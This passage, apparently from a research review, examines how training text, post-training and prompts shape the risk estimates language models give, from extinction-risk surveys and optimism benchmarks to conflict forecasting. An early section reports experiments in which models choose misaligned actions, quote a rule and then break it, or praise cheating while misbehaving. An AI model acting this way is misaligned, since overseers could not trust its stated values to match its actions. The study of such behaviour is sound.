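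An experiment on models of up to 110 billion parameters supports the idea that later training decides how much of the text's effect survives. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model sends out trading ships and can either follow a charter of rules or pick the cheapest crew. The largest model read 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. It then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

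When the team changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent. Those few demonstrations had more effect than a vast amount of text describing how dispatchers behave.

### Acting dangerously and judging danger likely

All these studies cast the model as an AI, or as someone doing a job, and record what it does, which is separate from how likely it considers a danger. A model could refuse every chance to deceive its developers and still put the risk of deceptive AI at 40 percent.

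The Tice team checked its questions on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Its knowledge of AI was the same in both cases, so the score depends heavily on the role the model is told to play.

For a base model the distinction is less sharp. It has no settled character, and its choice between A and B is a prediction of what an AI assistant would do in that situation. The rise from 45 to 74 percent after late stories of misaligned AI therefore reflects a change in how the model predicts AI systems will behave. These percentages still don't measure the probability it assigns to misbehaviour. A model that gave the misaligned action a probability only slightly above 50 percent in every scenario would choose it every time and score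 100 percent.

This route from text to behaviour also has no obvious equivalent for other dangers. A chatbot constantly reads that it is an AI, so writing about AI bears on how it should act, whereas writing about floods or bankruptcies does not describe the chatbot at all. If alarmist articles raise its estimate of how often small firms close after a cyberattack, they must do so through some other route, such as the coverage rates and repeated figures that other experiments have examined.

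A model's behaviour can also change while what it says stays the same. After the 164 altered examples, the ship-dispatching model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. When Baines and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with reinforcement learning, they saw models quote the charter in their reasoning and then choose the cheaper crew. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a model that had read documents presenting a form of cheating as acceptable. The model spoke well of the cheating when asked, but the documents did not prevent broader misbehaviour once it learned to cheat.

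This makes OpenAI's results less reassuring about stated risks. Reasoning training may remove the influence of alarming text on what a model does but not on what it says. The wording of a question about risk could also change which character's opinion a model gives, since Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

Tice and colleagues released their models, so other researchers can ask the models about risk directly, but no published study appears to have done so. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, leaves it to future work to test whether models' estimates persist when developers exclude published estimates from the training data.

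The most useful comparison would be between the two versions that read stories only in the final billion tokens. They started from the same unfiltered model and read the same amount of added text, so they differ mainly in what the AIs in the stories do. Comparing them also avoids the effects of the blocklist, which removed some text by accident. Researchers could ask both versions, and the model they started from, how likely an AI system is to deceive its developers. They could also ask about the risk of heart attacks and floods to see whether any change is limited to AI.

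Many of the aligned stories describe an AI that considers the misaligned action before rejecting it, which makes this experiment more informative. If reading about a danger is enough to make the model think it more likely, both sets of stories should raise the estimate. If the model responds to how often the AIs in its text misbehave, the misaligned stories should raise the estimate and the aligned ones should lower it. Models of this size are poor at putting numbers on likelihoods, so asking them to choose between ranges, with the question worded in many different ways, would be safer than relying on a single percentage.

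## What risk levels models state when asked

Surveys of finished models show which risk levels the models state and how those levels change with the question. They reveal much less about where the numbers came from, because pretraining and post-training have both shaped the models' answers.

### A 10 percent risk of catastrophe

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered this question. Each model also gave a 90 percent confidence range for the probability, picked the most likely cause from a list of four, and wrote a short explanation. The models had no web access. Kauk repeated every query five times, and the survey cost about $35.

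| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The median model stated a risk twice as high as the median researcher did. But the models' mean was 6 points lower than the researchers', because some researchers gave very high answers and hardly any models did.

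The models' figures also differed from one another far less than the researchers' did. This is partly because each model's figure is the mean of five answers, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still about a quarter of the researchers'.

The researchers' answers are a questionable standard for judging the models' answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspects that such non-responses skew the results. There is also no record of past cases to check the answers against, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine these odds. Kauk's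 survey therefore shows what models say about this risk, but it can't establish whether they overstate it.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the fitted estimate rises from 7.0 percent at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2 percent at $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, but expensive models may also differ from cheap ones in their training text and post-training.

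Newer models' estimates were not clearly higher or lower than those of older models, but they varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers, although a joint test of all regions fell just short of statistical significance.

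Longer reasoning hardly changed the best estimate but widened the range around it, mostly by raising the top. Compared with medium effort, the top of the range was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning.

In 88 percent of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Competitive pressure between companies or countries accounted for 10 percent, failures inside organisations for 1 percent, and deliberate misuse for almost none. Loss of control is a common theme in science fiction, so this result fits the idea that training text influences the threats models describe. But the wording of the question also makes that answer more likely, because a permanent loss of human power is close to a definition of losing control. Kauk had no human answers about causes to compare with the models'.

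### Where the 10 percent might come from

There are at least three possible sources for the figure: alarmist writing about AI, published polls of experts, and post-training.

Popular articles about AI catastrophe often include numbers. Axios, for example, explains "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and notes that some people use it to mean extinction while others include lesser disasters. A model could learn high figures from many such pages. However, if models simply reproduced the range of published figures, their estimates should vary about as much as people's do. And if writing about AI doom has grown since 2023, newer models have probably been trained on more of it, yet they did not give clearly higher estimates. Neither point is conclusive, because a model might average the figures in its training data, and Kauk's margin of error allows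 for a modest rise from year to year.

Polls explain a figure of 10 percent more directly. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that collects warnings from scientists, cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended AI conferences. In that survey, 48 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Slightly more than half therefore put the risk lower, but the result is easy to shorten to "researchers put the risk at 10 percent". The survey also asked about extinction caused by humans failing to control AI, and the median answer to that question was 10 percent.

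Kauk found that 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys or experts, counting any explanation that contained a word such as "poll", "researcher" or "forecaster". This figure may be too low, because the explanations were limited to 150 words and Kauk did not analyse the models' reasoning. It may also be too high, because an explanation that says only "experts disagree" would count. The researchers' median answer to the question Kauk used was 5 percent, so the models were not simply repeating it.

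Expert polls and alarmist writing are two possible explanations for the risk levels that models state, but they overlap because articles that warn of catastrophe quote polls. A model could have learned an accurate poll result from an article that exaggerates everything else.

Post-training could explain why the models agree so closely. Developers may train assistants to give measured answers on disputed subjects, and 10 percent is high enough to suggest a serious danger without sounding extreme. Kauk suggests that newer models may agree more because they share training data or were aligned with similar methods. Separating these possibilities would require asking base models the same question, but the survey covered only general-purpose models for chat, instructions or reasoning.

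The wording of the question may matter too. In *Chance AI ends humanity*, an informal poll by the software company Opper, five of six models chose 10 percent from a list of eight figures. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, which asked about superintelligent AI and counted permanent disempowerment as doom, three of five models chose the 26 to 50 percent range.

Polls have the most direct support of the three explanations, and post-training accounts well for the narrow spread. The survey contains no evidence specific to alarmist articles. Asking the same models about a danger that gets heavy coverage but has no famous poll would be a useful next step. If their answers still clustered tightly around one figure, polls could not be the reason.

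### A score for optimism

When a model gives a high probability of something bad, it may be leaning towards bad outcomes, or it may just tend to give high numbers. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to detect a lean by asking about both outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop that might start selling online. In separate queries, each model gave the probability of success and the probability of failure, from 0 to 100. The score for each pair of answers is

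Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with average scores from +4.2 to +16.6. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

If the labels were right, they would count against the idea that alarming text has made models gloomy. But removing the brackets gives

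Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the answers for success and failure doesn't change the score. A model that rated success at 50 and failure at 70 would score +20, which counts as optimistic even though it rated failure as more likely. With success at 10 and failure at 90, the score would be zero.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 percent chance of passing an exam and a 20 percent chance of failing it. Cho and Koshiyama describe this response as pessimistic because its Skew is −8, although the stated chance of passing is more than three times the chance of failing.

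Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain how to separate a lean from a habit of giving high numbers. They work with questionnaires that contain opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 is not revealing much about worry. That person has a response bias, which is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the statement says. Adding the answers to opposite statements measures the response bias, and subtracting one from the other measures the trait. Applied to *OptimismBench*, this gives

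response bias = (P(success) + P(failure)) / 2 − 50

lean towards success = (P(success) − P(failure)) / 2

Skew is therefore twice the response bias. It does reveal a real fault, since the probabilities of success and failure should add up to 100, but it does not measure optimism. Cho and Koshiyama published separate averages for six models, from a smaller pilot run, which make it possible to calculate the difference:

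| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Their label | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | Optimistic | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | Optimistic | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | Optimistic | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | Optimistic | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | Optimistic | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | Pessimistic | −5.5 |

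On average, four of the six models rated failure as more likely than success, including three labelled optimistic. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 favoured failure by more than Sonnet 4.6 did. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise the problem when they note that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers, which they call "joint inflation, not directional optimism".

Even the difference between the two answers doesn't show that a model is too pessimistic. The scenarios are invented, so they have no true answer, and most shops in this position might fail to make a profit online. Cho and Koshiyama also conclude that Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities and does not overestimate risks, but they assume that 50 is the right answer to both questions.

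The owner of the small accounting firm could still ask the question both ways. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance that an attacked firm closes within six months at 35 percent and, in a new conversation, puts the chance that it stays open at 75 percent. The second answer implies a 25 percent chance of closing, so the average is 30 percent. Averaging cancels a tendency to give high numbers if the tendency affects both answers equally. It does not correct an error about how often firms close, because that error would push the implied chance of closing in the same direction in both answers.

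### How post-training and context move the numbers

*OptimismBench* also compares 11 base models with their post-trained chat versions. Each pair has the same architecture and pretraining, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of post-training, which Kauk's survey could not do.

| Model family | Pairs | Change in Skew after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
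| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

Skew adds two answers together, so the Gemma result means the model's probabilities rose by an average of about 27 points. The average rise was about 20 points for the smallest Llama model, and the largest average fall among the Qwen models was about 8 points.

The Mistral base model gave a usable answer only about 11 percent of the time, and two of the Llama base models about 60 percent of the time. The instructions ran to about 1,000 tokens, and base models are not trained to follow instructions, so part of the change may come from the chat models following them better.

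With that reservation, the comparison shows that post-training can move stated probabilities by tens of percentage points even when the pretraining text is the same. The direction of the change differed between model families, so no single correction would recover the base model's probabilities.

The comparison doesn't show whether post-training made the models' answers more alarmed. If a model's success answers fell by 20 points and its failure answers rose by 20, its Skew would not change. Cho and Koshiyama have released the responses, so other researchers could calculate the difference between the success and failure answers in each pair.

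The team also tested how much one sentence of context changes a model's estimate. In a scenario about a startup, the encouraging sentence said the company had kept several customers through multiple contracts, and the discouraging one said its expenses were growing almost as fast as its revenue. Across scenarios, an encouraging sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet, the only models in this test.

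Some of that movement is reasonable because the added sentences contain relevant information, but there is no standard for how far a good forecaster should have moved. Another of the benchmark's tests is more concerning. The team changed the evidence in steps that should have moved the probability steadily in one direction, and five models moved the wrong way in 28 to 33 percent of the English comparisons. A chatbot that searches the web before answering might therefore shift its estimate considerably, and not always by a sensible amount, because of one alarming sentence.

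The models had this trouble only when the scenario didn't state the probability and they had to produce one themselves. When told that a graduate programme admits 25 percent of applicants, for example, every model repeated the figure.

### Questionnaires about risk

Other researchers have given models questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, used one that covers ethical, financial, health, recreational and social risks. Respondents rate how risky various activities are and, separately, how likely they would be to do them. Most of the 20 models in the main comparison dated from 2022 to 2024.

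The models rated moral and health risks as far more serious than people do, and they expressed high concern even about recreational risks such as extreme sports. But when asked about taking the risks, they often gave less cautious answers than people. At first sight, this looks like good evidence of alarm, because the models seem to have learned from many warnings to rate risks as serious but not to avoid them.

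Response bias would be a simpler explanation. A higher number always means more danger on the first set of questions and more willingness to take the risk on the second, so a model that tends to choose high numbers would appear both alarmed and reckless. This is close to what the team observed. The team did not test for response bias.

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 scales and tasks, 24 of them about risk. On a personality questionnaire, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items. The bias was about 1.7 times as large on the risk measures as on the personality scales. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the bias would not make every model's answers look alarmist.

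How consistent the models appeared also depended on the questionnaire's design. When nearly all items were worded in the same direction, the models' answers agreed closely, as if they reflected a stable attitude, but the consistency fell to about zero when half the items were reversed. Commercial models did better than open ones but were still outside the human range. Similar answering habits may have affected the neuroticism scores in the experiments with junk posts and AI stories, which is a reason to give small changes in those scores little weight.

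*Rationality Check!* scores higher perceived risk as more rational, so a model that called every activity extremely dangerous would get full marks on that scale. A developer who tuned a model to this part of the benchmark would be rewarding it for rating activities as more dangerous.

An earlier study, *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024), gave the same questionnaire to other models and found no clear relationship between model size and attitude to risk. It suggests that one Qwen model's tolerance of financial risk may come from training on financial data, but it does not test this.

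A cautious answer can also reflect a preference rather than a belief about the danger. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) points out that common tests cannot distinguish a model that misjudges a risk from one that prefers to take or avoid it. Someone may decline to skydive while knowing that fatal accidents are rare. Only misjudgement matters to the question of whether alarming text raises stated probabilities, and these tests do not measure it separately.

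### Press freedom

Unlike attitudes to risk, a country's press freedom has an expert rating that models' answers can be compared with. For *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025), Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues gave six models the 117 questions that Reporters Without Borders uses to rate 180 countries. The models chose from fixed answers, which the researchers converted into scores from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more freedom.

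All six models rated most countries as less free than the experts did:

| Model | Countries rated below the expert score | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97% | −16.8 |
| Gemini | 96% | −16.8 |
| Qwen | 93% | −16.0 |
| Falcon | 89% | −16.6 |
| Mistral | 87% | −11.9 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | −5.6 |

These percentages come from the body of the paper. The abstract's range of 71 to 93 percent does not match the figures for ChatGPT and Gemini.

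The gap was largest for the countries that experts consider freest. Loaiza and colleagues believe that the training text is partly responsible. Journalists in free countries can report attacks on the press and criticise their governments, while authoritarian governments suppress such reports. A model trained on this coverage could learn more bad news about Norway's press than about a dictatorship's. This reporting bias would make the safest places look worse. The idea is plausible, but the researchers did not measure or vary the training text.

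There is also a statistical explanation for the pattern. The researchers calculated

gap = model score − expert score

and then tested whether the gap depended on the expert score. Suppose a model's score follows a straight line, *a* + *b* × expert score. The gap is then

gap = *a* + (*b* − 1) × expert score

so it shrinks or becomes more negative as freedom rises whenever *b* is below 1. Across all six models, the slope was −0.251, which means that *b* was about 0.75. If experts rated one country 10 points freer than another, the models rated it about 7.5 points freer.

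Any two imperfect sets of ratings tend to produce this result. If the two sets have the same spread, *b* equals the correlation between them, which is below 1 unless they agree perfectly. Two groups of human experts whose ratings correlated at 0.75 would show the same slope, even if neither group was especially critical of free countries. Using the models' scores as the baseline instead would make the experts appear harshest on the countries that the models rated freest.

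The answer options could add to the effect. In the example the researchers print, "No opinion" is the middle of five choices and scores 50. A model that often chose it would lower the scores of free countries and raise those of unfree countries.

Neither explanation accounts for the overall gap, since most countries scored too low, not just the free ones. Shuffling the answer options for 22 countries did not remove the gap. Reporters Without Borders does not publish its experts' answers to individual questions, so it is impossible to see which questions the models answered more harshly. The experts could also be too generous, and the researchers used only one index.

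Five of the six models rated their developer's home country more favourably than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, placed China nearly 20 points above the expert score. General pessimism in the training text would not produce such exceptions. Text in the developer's language might, and so could post-training, but the study can't separate the two.

### Crime and causes of death

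Researchers can test explanations based on training text by searching a public corpus. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) did this for crime. They asked seven models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe), then compared the ratings with recorded violent crime.

Every model tended to rate Chicago neighbourhoods with more violent crime as less safe, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.80. Six of the seven models did the same in Los Angeles, while the result for the seventh was too weak to be sure of.

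But in Los Angeles, all seven models also rated areas with more Hispanic residents as less safe than other areas with similar crime and income. GPT-4o-mini rated a neighbourhood that was 78 percent Hispanic 1.14 points less safe than an otherwise equal one that was 11 percent Hispanic. Nguyen and Lin could not tell whether the share of Black residents had a separate effect on ratings in Chicago, because it is too closely linked to crime there.

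They then tested whether the models rate places lower simply because people write about them a lot. They counted how often each neighbourhood's name appears in Dolma, a public pretraining corpus, and how many views its Wikipedia page received. Controlling for both did not weaken the effect in any of the models, so the number of mentions alone does not explain the bias.

The content of those mentions could still explain it. Counting names doesn't distinguish a report of a shooting from a restaurant review. A better test of the coverage theory would divide the number of crime reports about each neighbourhood by the number of crimes recorded there. For models whose training data is secret, Dolma is also only a stand-in for that data.

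Another experiment by Nguyen and Lin suggests that the ratings depend on associations with names. They asked GPT-4o-mini about Chicago neighbourhoods as if they were in Los Angeles, and vice versa. Its ratings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.89 between those for the true and false locations. For example, it rated "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles" much as it rated Englewood in Chicago.

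The link between a neighbourhood's ethnic make-up and lower safety ratings remained when GPT-4o-mini was told how each neighbourhood's crime rate ranked within its city. In Los Angeles, it was about as strong as before. The models in *OptimismBench* repeated stated probabilities perfectly, but they only had to give back the figure they were told. GPT-4o-mini had to turn a crime ranking into a safety rating, which left room for other associations. Similarly, a chatbot that knows the general closure rate might adjust it too far when the owner of the accounting firm mentions a cyberattack.

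*Revisiting Broken Windows Theory* (2025) reviews surveys in which Americans overestimate the amount of violent crime, and notes that people who follow local crime news tend to see themselves as more at risk. Nguyen and Lin's study shows which neighbourhoods a model rates as too dangerous relative to others. It cannot show whether models overestimate crime in general, because no crime rate corresponds to a safety rating of 6. To test that, researchers would have to ask models for something countable, such as robberies per 1,000 residents.

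Causes of death would suit such a test even better, because researchers have measured both the death rates and the coverage. Studies that ask models for those rates are hard to find. The closest evidence is a task in *Rationality Check!* based on the 1978 study of how people judge the frequency of lethal events. Five of the more advanced models, including GPT-4o, were less prone than people to most of the errors in that part of the benchmark, including the one this task tests. This suggests they judged the frequencies fairly well, but the benchmark reports how often a model answers correctly, not what percentage it would give for each cause.

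Researchers could fill this gap with little effort by asking models what share of Americans die from each of the 14 causes that Isch tracked in the news. They could then compare the answers with the true shares and the coverage rates to estimate *k*, the extent to which a model fails to correct for coverage. Repeating the test with the base and chat versions of the same model would show whether post-training changes *k*.

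## Forecasts scored against what happened

Forecasting questions can show whether a stated risk is too high, which most of the questions in those surveys can't because they have no known answer. A researcher asks a model how likely an event is to happen before a certain date, waits, and records whether it happened. After a few hundred such questions, the researcher can see whether the average stated probability is higher than the share of events that happened. This is the strongest test of calibration available, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the danger, and a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that took place after its training.

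Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction this way. No one would be left to record an extinction, and a century without one would fit a forecast of 10 percent nearly as well as one of 0.1 percent. The closest substitute is models' records on wars, epidemics and bankruptcies, but accuracy on those may not carry over to extinction. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions.

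### Experts and machines

In one test, the best AI model seemed to forecast about as well as experts. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news summaries and 334 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a mean Brier score of 0.135 (lower is better), while the experts' mean was 0.157. Lu gives the experts' score as 0.0225, but that is their median, which is much lower because a few bad misses raise the mean and hardly affect the median. The experts answered only 157 of the questions, so the means are not strictly comparable.

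Metaculus' own tournaments are better evidence that experts led at the time. They compare a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck.

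ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. It generates some questions from databases and takes others from prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

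These results count against the idea that AI forecasts are hopelessly distorted, but they come from elaborate systems, not ordinary chatbots. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for news, filters it and combines the forecasts of several models. Metaculus reminds its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which would counteract a tendency to expect dramatic events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a system with web access could also look up the market price and copy it.

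The published rankings also sort results by type of question, not by whether the event would be bad, so they might not show that a system is accurate about elections and company earnings but too pessimistic in its forecasts about wars. ForecastBench has plenty of questions for comparing forecasts of bad events with forecasts of other events. In a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest.

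### Why rare dangers barely affect the score

Suppose an event has a true probability of *b* and a forecaster states *q*. The expected Brier score is

b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

A forecaster who states the true probability *b* scores *b*(1 − *b*) on average, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5 percent chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50 percent on the other questions averages 0.125. One who answers 5 percent for every rare event but lowers the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, and wins because lower scores are better.

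The second term of the formula is the penalty for exaggeration. If a danger has a 2 percent chance and a model's forecast is 10 percent, the penalty is 0.08² = 0.0064, the same as for a forecast of 58 percent on a coin toss. A system could exaggerate every rare danger fivefold and still match superforecasters' scores by doing slightly better on questions with probabilities nearer 50 percent.

A model may overstate the chance of a rare event because it leans towards 50 percent when it doesn't know the answer, rather than because it is alarmist. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, found that the most common forecasts from four older models on 100 questions were close to 50 percent. To separate alarm from this tendency, a researcher would need to compare forecasts for harmful and harmless events that happen equally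 often. With 500 events of each kind and a true rate of 5 percent, chance would typically move the observed rate by about one percentage point, so a five-point overstatement for the harmful ones would be easy to see.

A model that exaggerates danger could also look well calibrated because of how the questions were chosen. Some researchers write forecasting questions after the events, using news articles. Paleka and colleagues note that news favours things that happened over things that unsurprisingly did not. Dangers therefore come true more often in these questions than in the world at large.

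In Lu's 2025 test, models were reasonably calibrated when they gave an event less than a 10 percent chance. Errors were larger at high probabilities, where Qwen3-32B gave near-certain forecasts for events that happened half the time. This is overconfidence, but the questions mixed elections, inflation figures and film awards, so the result is little evidence of how models estimate dangers.

### Epidemics that stop growing

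Errors about the size of a disaster can be larger than errors about whether one occurs. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed about 30 models the early part of a data series, such as weekly measles cases, and asked how it would continue. Each model gave five values, from a low one that the outcome should have a 90 percent chance of exceeding to a high one that it should have a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

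The team scored these with a measure called CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here *F(z)* is the stated probability that the outcome is at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and the bracket equals 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The Brier score for a single question such as "Will cases exceed 1,000?" is at most 1, while CRPS keeps growing the further a forecast overshoots.

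Merrill and colleagues tested models' forecasts on 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead, by which time most outbreaks had peaked. Those models had set the high end of their forecast range too high. An ordinary Brier score at one threshold did not show this decline in long-range accuracy.

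The models' measles forecasts were too high because the models extended a steep curve, whatever it measured. Alarm about disease can't explain the error in the main test, which gave the models only unlabelled numbers. Their forecasts were also too high for American home prices in the years before the crash, when a high forecast understated the risk. In a comparison of Llama models, larger size and post-training each made the error worse.

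Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. On COVID-19, naming the country and the starting date reversed the pattern, so more capable models did better. On hyperinflation, it made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that Brazil's 1980s inflation might stabilise after a currency reform, then gave central estimates about seven million times too high. A test that attributed such forecasts to frightening articles would be badly wrong.

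Feedback from real outcomes can correct miscalibration. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) trained a model to forecast disruptions from news and scored its forecasts against what happened. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 17.4 to about 5 percentage points. The size of the gap doesn't show whether the untrained model overestimated or underestimated the risk.

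### Where wars get the most coverage

The best test so far of whether coverage raises predictions of danger is a study of armed conflict. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) counted English-language news articles per recorded conflict event in 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. As with natural disasters, coverage was uneven, ranging from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Nemkova reports this as a 224-fold gap.

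Nemkova then asked two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether deaths from conflict in a country would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level during a 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. The paper reports how many escalations each model caught and how many of its warnings were correct, from which it is possible to work out how often each one predicted escalation:

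| Articles per event | Cases | Escalation occurred | Llama predicted it | GPT-4o predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 210 | 25% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 to 10 | 330 | 22% | 64% | 39% |
| More than 10 | 120 | 4% | 29% | 0% |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries, and GPT-4o predicted it in none of the 120 cases from the most-covered countries (last row), so more coverage did not simply mean a higher stated risk.

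But the last row is weak evidence. It contains only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel, so GPT-4o was right 115 times out of 120 by predicting no escalation every time. The group also includes Poland and Belarus, which had no escalations, and Poland was covered mainly because of refugees from the war in Ukraine. Israel, the most heavily covered country, fits the simple view, since Llama predicted escalation there in all 30 months and it happened in one.

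A different version of the coverage theory could explain the pattern. Much of the English-language coverage of Myanmar or South Sudan may be about fighting, while writing about Poland also covers football, elections and holidays. A model might then associate Myanmar with war even though each battle there gets little attention. This explanation depends on what share of the writing about each country concerns violence. Nemkova did not measure that share and did not have access to the models' training data.

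The question may have misled the models. Escalation meant a rise above a country's own recent level of fighting, so a country with constant heavy fighting could go months without escalation. A model that considered only whether there was a war would forecast escalation there every time.

Escalation occurred in 20 percent of the 660 cases, but Llama predicted it in 69 percent and GPT-4o in 41 percent. Both models therefore predicted escalation far too often, although a "yes" is not a stated probability, since it could mean 51 percent or 99 percent.

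In a second run, Nemkova added the number of conflict events in each of three preceding months and concluded that this made the forecasts worse. The conclusion depends on the score, which is called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct warnings / (all warnings + all escalations)

Always answering "yes" to these questions gives an F1 of 0.333, while always answering "no" gives zero, despite being right 80 percent of the time. With the event counts, Llama's F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252. But the share of its answers that were warnings fell from 69 to 30 percent, and GPT-4o's share fell from 41 to 23 percent, both much closer to the true rate of 20 percent.

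Three numbers had removed most of the models' excess alarm, but their warnings were still no more accurate than picking months at random. About 21 percent of Llama's warnings and 16 percent of GPT-4o's were correct. A simple statistical model that used figures on recent violence and no country names did better, with an F1 of 0.402.

Both language models date from 2024, and part of the test period came before their training ended. Newer models that reason before answering might do better.

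### Reading the news before answering

A chatbot that searches the web before it answers has a second source of distortion. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured it on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, where the events happened in 15 percent of cases. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama-based Hermes-3 8B. The models answered either from memory or after reading articles from a large news archive that software had collected before each forecast's date.

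| Setting | Average forecast | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, with news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Qwen, with news, base-rate prompt and stricter selection | 39% | 0.184 | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, with news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.750 |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0.127 | – |

The ranking column gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing. News slightly improved both models' ranking while pushing their forecasts further above the true rate. Every version scored worse than a forecaster who ignored the questions and always answered 15 percent. That forecaster's score is

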